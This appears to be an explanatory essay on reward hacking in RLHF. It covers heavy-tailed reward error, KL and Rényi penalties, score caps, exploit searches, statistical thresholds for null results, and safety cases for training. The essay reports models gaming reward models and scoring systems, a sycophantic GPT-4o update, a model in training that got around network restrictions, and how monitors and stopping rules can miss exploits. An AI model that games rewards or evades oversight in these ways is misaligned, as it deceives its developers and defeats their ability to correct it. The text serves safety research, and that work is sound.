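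| Score $t$ | How often the policy must reach it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain the extra point falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, with a heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies' average true reward ends up no higher than the starting policy's. With a light-tailed proxy reward, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average proxy reward.

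The policy in the last row isn't a disaster by itself. It gives an absurdly overrated response once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, so the failure is mainly that the proxy reward rises and nothing improves. In fact, if true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the loss in true reward to

$$\sqrt{K/2}$$

A KL budget of 0.02 nats caps the loss at 0.1, however bad the reward model is, and this can be proved without any search. But the bound becomes useless at 2 nats, where the cap reaches 1, and it doesn't guarantee that training helps.

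Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee good results either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but their proof assumes that the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and that the true reward has no upper bound. They think the errors of real reward models aren't independent of true reward. In one of their examples, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. These errors average zero at every level of true reward. Selecting for very high scores still mostly finds mediocre responses that the model overrates, so the average true reward never gets far above 1.

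### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and had a Llama chat model write 16,000 responses, which were more natural, for Starling to score. The small model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the natural responses looked roughly normal, which suggests they were light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random strings were light-tailed too.

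Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran a directed search that swapped tokens to raise Starling's score. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of about −0.33 for the Llama model's responses. The string was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats. That policy would raise the average score by only 0.026 points. Picking the best of many ordinary responses would raise it far more for the same divergence.

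This is a null result from a directed search, and Kwa and colleagues treat it as one. They note that they covered only a tiny fraction of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and that better optimization might find heavier tails. Zhang, Huo and colleagues found high-scoring gibberish on a different reward model, so such responses can exist. Whether they matter depends on how much KL divergence a policy needs to produce them, and a starting policy almost never writes gibberish.

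In a later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report that common public reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To make the tails heavy, they raised the absolute value of each score from a small reward model to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against these transformed scores and used a larger reward model as the gold standard.

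With the transformed scores and a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the gold score rose and then collapsed. They then replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

which, for $\alpha$ above 1, punishes a few enormous probability ratios much more than KL divergence does. The gold score then typically rose and levelled off. They kept the weight of the penalty the same throughout, though, and Rényi divergence with $\alpha>1$ is never smaller than KL divergence, so part of the improvement may come simply from a heavier penalty.

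The transformation never changes which of two responses scores higher, so a search for misranked pairs would find the same exploits, or none, before and after it. Yet training against the original and transformed scores went differently. A developer who searches for misranked pairs and finds none has tested the order of the scores but not their size.

Capping the scores is a cheaper remedy, and it makes a failed search more useful. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose the developer caps the proxy reward at $b$ points above the starting policy's average for each prompt. Under the best policy for the KL-penalized objective, no response can then become more than

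$$M = e^{b/\beta}$$

times as probable as it was. This supplies the limit on probability ratios that random sampling needs before it can say anything about a trained policy. If $b$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, $M$ is about 148. The upper bound from the developer's 10,000 clean samples rises from 0.03% to 4.5%, and covers the optimal policy whatever exploits the reward model has.

That is a worst-case guarantee with a failed search as one of its premises. Real training may not end at the optimal policy, so the developer would still have to check the probability ratios. The cap also removes any incentive to improve a response once its reward reaches the cap. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping rewards can itself make them wrong.

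### When a search is complete

A worst-case guarantee for very short responses doesn't require a cap or a smoothness assumption, because every possible response can be scored. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens to score, depending on the reward model, including code fragments and emoji.

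Complete scoring can't have missed a high-scoring response for that prompt and that length, so a developer would need to judge only the responses above the threshold. It also showed that a few tokens scored highly both when the team asked for the best thing ever and when it asked for the worst. These included "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", an invented word for the realization that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. "Sonder" is a poor answer to the question about the worst thing, so its high score there looks like a small exploit.

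Two reward models from the same developer also gave their highest scores to quite different words, one to "LOVE" and the other to "freedom". A complete search of one reward model is therefore weak evidence about another, even a closely related one.

Scoring every possible response is practical only when responses are very short. At a million responses per second, a developer would need about four and a half hours to score every two-token response from a 128,000-token vocabulary, and 66 years to score every three-token response. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search, which doesn't check every possibility.

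Their results also show that searching every short response doesn't establish a maximum score for longer ones. On one reward model, the highest score for any single-token response to a prompt was about 4.6. The gradient-guided search found a three-token response to the same prompt, the word "LIFE" with some punctuation, that scored 9.4, about twice as high.

### Certified robustness is a different guarantee

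Research on image classifiers has methods that turn finitely many tests into a worst-case guarantee. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) defines the task of certified robustness as deciding whether a classifier's decision on one particular input stays the same under every added disturbance up to a given size.

Randomized smoothing is a leading method. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and takes the most common answer. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the radius within which that answer provably can't change:

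$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $p_1$ is a lower confidence bound on the share of the leading answer, $p_2$ is an upper bound on the share of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the bounds are 99% and 1%, the radius is about 1.16. Averaging over noise makes the guarantee possible because it gives the voted answer a smoothness that a raw reward model lacks.

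A certificate like this wouldn't rule out exploits, because it guarantees only that the score is stable, not that it is correct. If a reward model gives a high score to a repeated question and to everything close to it, the certificate would still hold. It also applies only near the inputs that the developer has tested, and an exploit may look nothing like them.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a certificate for reward models that disturbs the reward model instead of the text. For each response in a group, they calculate how far the reward model's final layer would have to change before training pushed that response's probability in the opposite direction:

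$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

$A_j$ is the response's score minus the group average, $h_j$ is the list of features that the final layer reads, and $\bar h$ is the group average of $h_j$. The training method gives less weight to responses with a small $\Delta_j$. In tests on summarization and general instructions, it beat the alternatives in most settings, as measured by a gold reward model.

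A large $\Delta_j$ means that similar reward models would agree about the response. That agreement shows that the update was in the right direction only if one of those models is correct. A badly overrated response can have a large $A_j$, and therefore a large radius $\Delta_j$, so the method can reduce exploitation but does not prove that exploits are absent.

### Ruling out only the catastrophic exploits

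A developer could reply that none of this matters much, because safety doesn't require a perfect reward model. A policy that uses too many bullet points or gives vague advice about eggs is a nuisance, but what the developer needs to rule out is a policy that learns to do something terrible.

Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing their definition in this direction, by counting two policies as misranked only if their true rewards differ by more than some $\varepsilon$. In the egg example, the largest drop in true reward that the reward model could score as an improvement is 0.1, so the model is no longer hackable when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 or more. Their theorem shows that nearly every reward model is hackable under the original definition, but it doesn't show this under the weaker one.

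The prior probability is also more favourable for the narrow claim. Suppose the developer thinks it 99% likely that the reward model has some mild exploit and 10% likely that it has a catastrophic one. If a search with a power of 0.9 against each and no false alarms finds nothing, those figures fall to 91% and 1.1%. The failed search therefore does little to show that the reward model has no exploits, but it is quite useful for showing that it has no catastrophic ones.

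However, the figure of 0.9 has to be the search's power to detect catastrophic exploits, which may be much lower than its power to detect gibberish. The judge must also recognize the catastrophe from the response alone, which is easier for bomb-making instructions than for advice that does harm months later. And the developer has to define "catastrophic" before the search, or they will be tempted to reclassify whatever the search finds as mild.

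The more severe a harm is, the lower the rate the developer can tolerate. A response that does a million times as much harm has to be a million times rarer to cause the same expected harm. Limits on the average loss, such as the one from Pinsker's inequality, assume that the loss from any single response is capped. If harms are heavy-tailed, the construction by Kwa and colleagues applies to them too, so a policy very close to the starting policy can have an enormous expected harm. Training would push the model towards such a policy only if the reward model overrated the harmful responses, which the search is supposed to check.

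When scores are capped, we can estimate roughly how much evidence a guarantee would take. Suppose the developer wants catastrophic exploits to make up at most one in a million of the trained policy's responses, and the cap ensures that no response becomes more than 148 times as probable. The starting policy's rate of catastrophic exploits would then have to be below about 7 in a billion. Showing that with 95% confidence would take around 445 million random samples from the starting policy with no catastrophic exploit among them, and a judge who would have recognized any that appeared.

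## What other evidence is needed before training on the reward model?

Few developers could check 445 million samples before deciding whether to start a training run. That decision depends on how much harm a mistake could do as well as on the evidence.

### How strong a null result has to be

Let $P$ be the probability, after the search, that the reward model has exploits of a stated kind. Training now risks the cost of a missed exploit, $C_{\text{miss}}$. Waiting risks the cost of a needless delay, $C_{\text{delay}}$. Training has the lower expected cost if

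$$P\,C_{\text{miss}} \le (1-P)\,C_{\text{delay}}$$

Let $L$ be $C_{\text{miss}}/C_{\text{delay}}$. Rearranging gives $P/(1-P) \le 1/L$, so the odds of exploits after the search must be at most 1 to $L$. Those odds are the prior odds, $O_0$, multiplied by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, so the search has to achieve

$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

Kaur derives this threshold for releasing a model and applies it to a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. If the prior odds are even, the regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 that the model is unsafe, the required ratio falls to 1/900.

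| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio needed | Failed searches needed, power 0.9 | Failed searches needed, power 0.68 | Clean random samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1/100 | 3 | 5 | 9,204 |
| 9 to 1 | 1/900 | 4 | 7 | 13,595 |

The searches in the table are independent and have a false-alarm rate of 0.1. If a team found 18 of 20 planted flaws, a cautious developer would use the column for a power of 0.68, because that is the low end of the confidence interval for the team's power. The last column compares an exploit rate of one in 1,000 with half that rate.

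The 10,000 clean samples in the running example are enough for a developer who starts from even odds between those two rates, but not for one who starts at 9 to 1, so the two developers could agree about everything in the search and still make different decisions. For an exploit rate of one in 10,000, even the first developer would need about 92,000 samples.

Both $L$ and the prior odds depend on the kind of exploit. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the reward model favours heavy formatting, but thinks that training on this flaw would do only a fiftieth as much harm as a delay ($L$ = 1/50). The threshold is then about 1/2, which one mediocre search can meet. For a dangerous exploit with prior odds of 1 to 9 and an $L$ of 1,000, the threshold is 9/1,000, so the developer needs far stronger evidence against this exploit even though it is much less likely.

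### What a report of a null result should state

Other people can apply the rule to a null result only if the report gives the likelihood ratio or the figures behind it. Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which developers would complete for each kind of harm and each model. The fields include the trial unit, the exact counts, the correlation between samples, the power on a positive control, the false-alarm rate, and the $L$ and prior odds that set the threshold. In the last field, the developer has to name the other evidence they rely on for harms too rare for any feasible sample to rule out.

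The template is for finished models, so a report on a reward model needs two more fields. The first is the judge's error rate. If the same judge checks the positive control, the measured power includes the judge's mistakes, but that one figure doesn't show whether the attacker failed to reach the planted exploit or the judge failed to recognise it. The second is training pressure, because training moves the policy away from the one the developer sampled. The report has to state how many training steps, how much KL divergence and which tools the null result is supposed to cover.

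Ulurmak and Kurban surveyed other researchers' attacks and recorded the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts for each. When a paper left these details out, they kept only a narrower claim without numbers. They want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance and to tie each result to one version of a model. For reward models, this means that a null result applies only until the developer retrains the model, even if the retraining was meant to fix a flaw.

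A report on the running example might look like this:

| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of exploit | Proxy reward above the starting policy's average for the prompt, true reward more than 1.96 standard deviations below it |
| Distribution or search method | Training prompts, answered by the starting policy without steering |
| Trial unit | One prompt with one response |
| Budget and result | 10,000 trials, no exploits |
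| Search power, if the judge is perfect | 99.995% at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 9.5% at 1 in 100,000 |
| Judge error | Not measured |
| Training pressure | Sets no limit on exploits beyond 8.1 nats |

The developer could measure how often the judge misses exploits by mixing known exploits in with ordinary responses. If the judge flagged 45 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the share it recognises would run from 78% to 97%. At 78%, the upper bound on the exploit rate would rise from 3 to about 3.8 in 10,000, which is a small correction. But this correction covers only exploits like those 50, which the developer already knew about.

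Kaur argues that laboratories already hold the data to complete the template. That is less true for a directed search of a reward model, because the developer would first have to train reward models with planted flaws. Most of the other entries take little work to complete.

### What precautions during training can add

The decision rule compares training now with waiting, but the developer could also train with precautions that make a missed exploit less costly. Suppose a missed exploit costs 100 times as much as a needless delay, while one that the developer catches partway through the run costs only 5 times as much, mostly in wasted computing. If the precautions catch 90% of exploits, the expected cost is

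$$0.9\times5 + 0.1\times100 = 14.5$$

The threshold loosens from 1/100 to about 1/15, so if the odds start even, two failed searches, each with a power of 0.9, are enough instead of three.

The value of a precaution depends mostly on how much its weaknesses differ from the search's, because the 90% catch rate has to apply to the exploits that the search missed. If the precautions have the same weaknesses as the search, they might catch only 10% of those exploits. The expected cost would then be 90.5, and the developer would still need three searches.

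The developer can cap how far the policy moves by ending the run when it reaches a set KL divergence from the starting policy. This works best against exploits that the starting policy almost never produces. An exploit that starts at one in a billion responses can make up at most about 6% of them at 1 nat. Finding no exploits in $n$ random samples also still provides some limit on the exploit rate at 1 nat, which is well below the $\ln(n/3)$ nats at which that limit disappears.

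A cap is much less effective against bad behaviors that are already common. A policy can go from flattering users in 5% of responses to 20% by moving only 0.14 nats. The developer's 10,000 samples would have contained about 500 flattering responses, so a search could miss this exploit only if the judge accepted flattery, and in that case the cap wouldn't prevent it either.

A limit on the number of training steps is easier to enforce but less precise, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further in the same number of steps. Both limits also restrict how much the policy can improve.

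**A second judge**, either a person or another model, can read samples of the policy's responses during the run. This catches exploits that were too rare to find beforehand but that training has made common. If an exploit has reached 1% of responses, 500 samples have a 99% chance of including it, though the judge still has to recognise it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first judge would accept every example of the kind of exploit in question. If every check relies on that judge, there is at least a 20% chance that all of them will miss the exploit if it exists. The likelihood ratio therefore can't fall below 0.2, however many searches are run. Kaur similarly argues that when a model recognises a test and follows a single strategy throughout it, this limits what any combination of tests can reveal.

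A second judge with an independent 20% chance of blindness lowers that floor to 0.04, and a third lowers it to 0.008. With an $L$ of 100, even a developer who starts from 1:1 odds would therefore need three judges with unrelated blind spots. Such judges are hard to find, because language models trained on similar text, and even human readers, may share a bias.

The reward also has to exclude the second judge's verdict. If training rewards the policy for scoring well with both judges, the policy will learn to exploit both. OpenAI has applied this idea to the reasoning that models write before they answer. It advises developers to hide this reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade the people or programs that monitor it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

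The developer can also search for exploits in later checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved partway through training. Sampling from each checkpoint lets the developer measure movement from the last policy they tested instead of from the starting policy. If the policy never moves more than 0.1 nats between tests, and each test finds no exploits in 10,000 samples, exploits can make up at most about 2.8% of responses at any point in the run, however far the policy ends up from where it began.

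Testing 20 checkpoints gives 20 chances to miss a rate that is too high. To be 95% confident in all 20 results together, the developer has to raise the upper bound at each checkpoint from 3 to 6 in 10,000, which raises the limit between tests to about 3.3%. Testing checkpoints is much more effective than enlarging the original search, though it requires 200,000 samples in total. Directed searches can also start from the latest checkpoint, so that the attacker has whatever skills the policy has learned.

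But if every search uses the same method and judge, all 20 may miss an exploit that the first couldn't detect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model that could work on tasks for a long time revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured. Staff paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. These were failures of a trained model, not known exploits of a reward model, but a developer who only repeats old searches could similarly miss exploits that appear in a new setting.

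The developer can decide before training what would end the run. For example, they might stop if proxy reward rises while the second judge's ratings fall, or if the policy's average proxy reward passes the highest score the search reached. Setting these rules in advance guards against people seeing a bad sign and carrying on because the run is expensive and the deadline is close.

A stopping rule that is too sensitive will stop good runs. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and there are 50 independent checks, about 40% of good runs will stop at least once. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about 0.5%, but a real exploit can then spread for another interval.

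The first rule also fails if the judge rates the exploit highly, because the judge's ratings would then rise along with the proxy reward. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had looked good on the company's metrics, so a rule based on those metrics would not have stopped it. The second rule doesn't depend on the judge, but it can miss an exploit that spreads without exceeding the highest score found in the search.

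### Safety cases for training

A developer who uses several of these measures needs to explain why they are enough together. Other safety-critical industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also applies the idea to training.

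In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines for developers include not rewarding exploits, having both people and AI agents review the training data, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to cheat. Adjusting the graders changes the reward, so a developer who does this would need to search for exploits again afterwards.

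*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, covers the decision to train. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers would also track where they had used a misaligned model's outputs, for example to grade other models. This matters for reward models because a policy that has learned an exploit can spread it by labeling data for the next reward model.

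A veto helps only if its holder can tell strong evidence from weak. Neither press account mentions a requirement to report a search's power, its judge's error rate or the amount of training that a null result covers.

OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, with a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

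Kaur suggests a stricter test for safety cases. If we can calculate a limit on how far each piece of evidence can shift the odds, then a safety case is unsound when its stated confidence is higher than all its evidence could support. Kaur hasn't worked out how to combine those limits, and doubts that the test will work on real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

### What developers disclose

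Public documents contain little of the data outsiders need for such a calculation. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures about frontier models and found only one measured outcome with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine described how strongly the results depended on each other. The review covered the behaviour of finished models, so it doesn't show how much developers disclose about tests of their reward models. If they report those tests the same way, readers can't calculate even a simple upper bound.

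Independent tests also tend to cover finished models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring system 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. These rates can't show whether the reward model was sound, because later training may have suppressed the cheating.

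Outside assessors with access to training records could provide further evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose access can include checkpoints, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

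Apollo's part of the work comes closest to testing the reward. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, where they will first examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.
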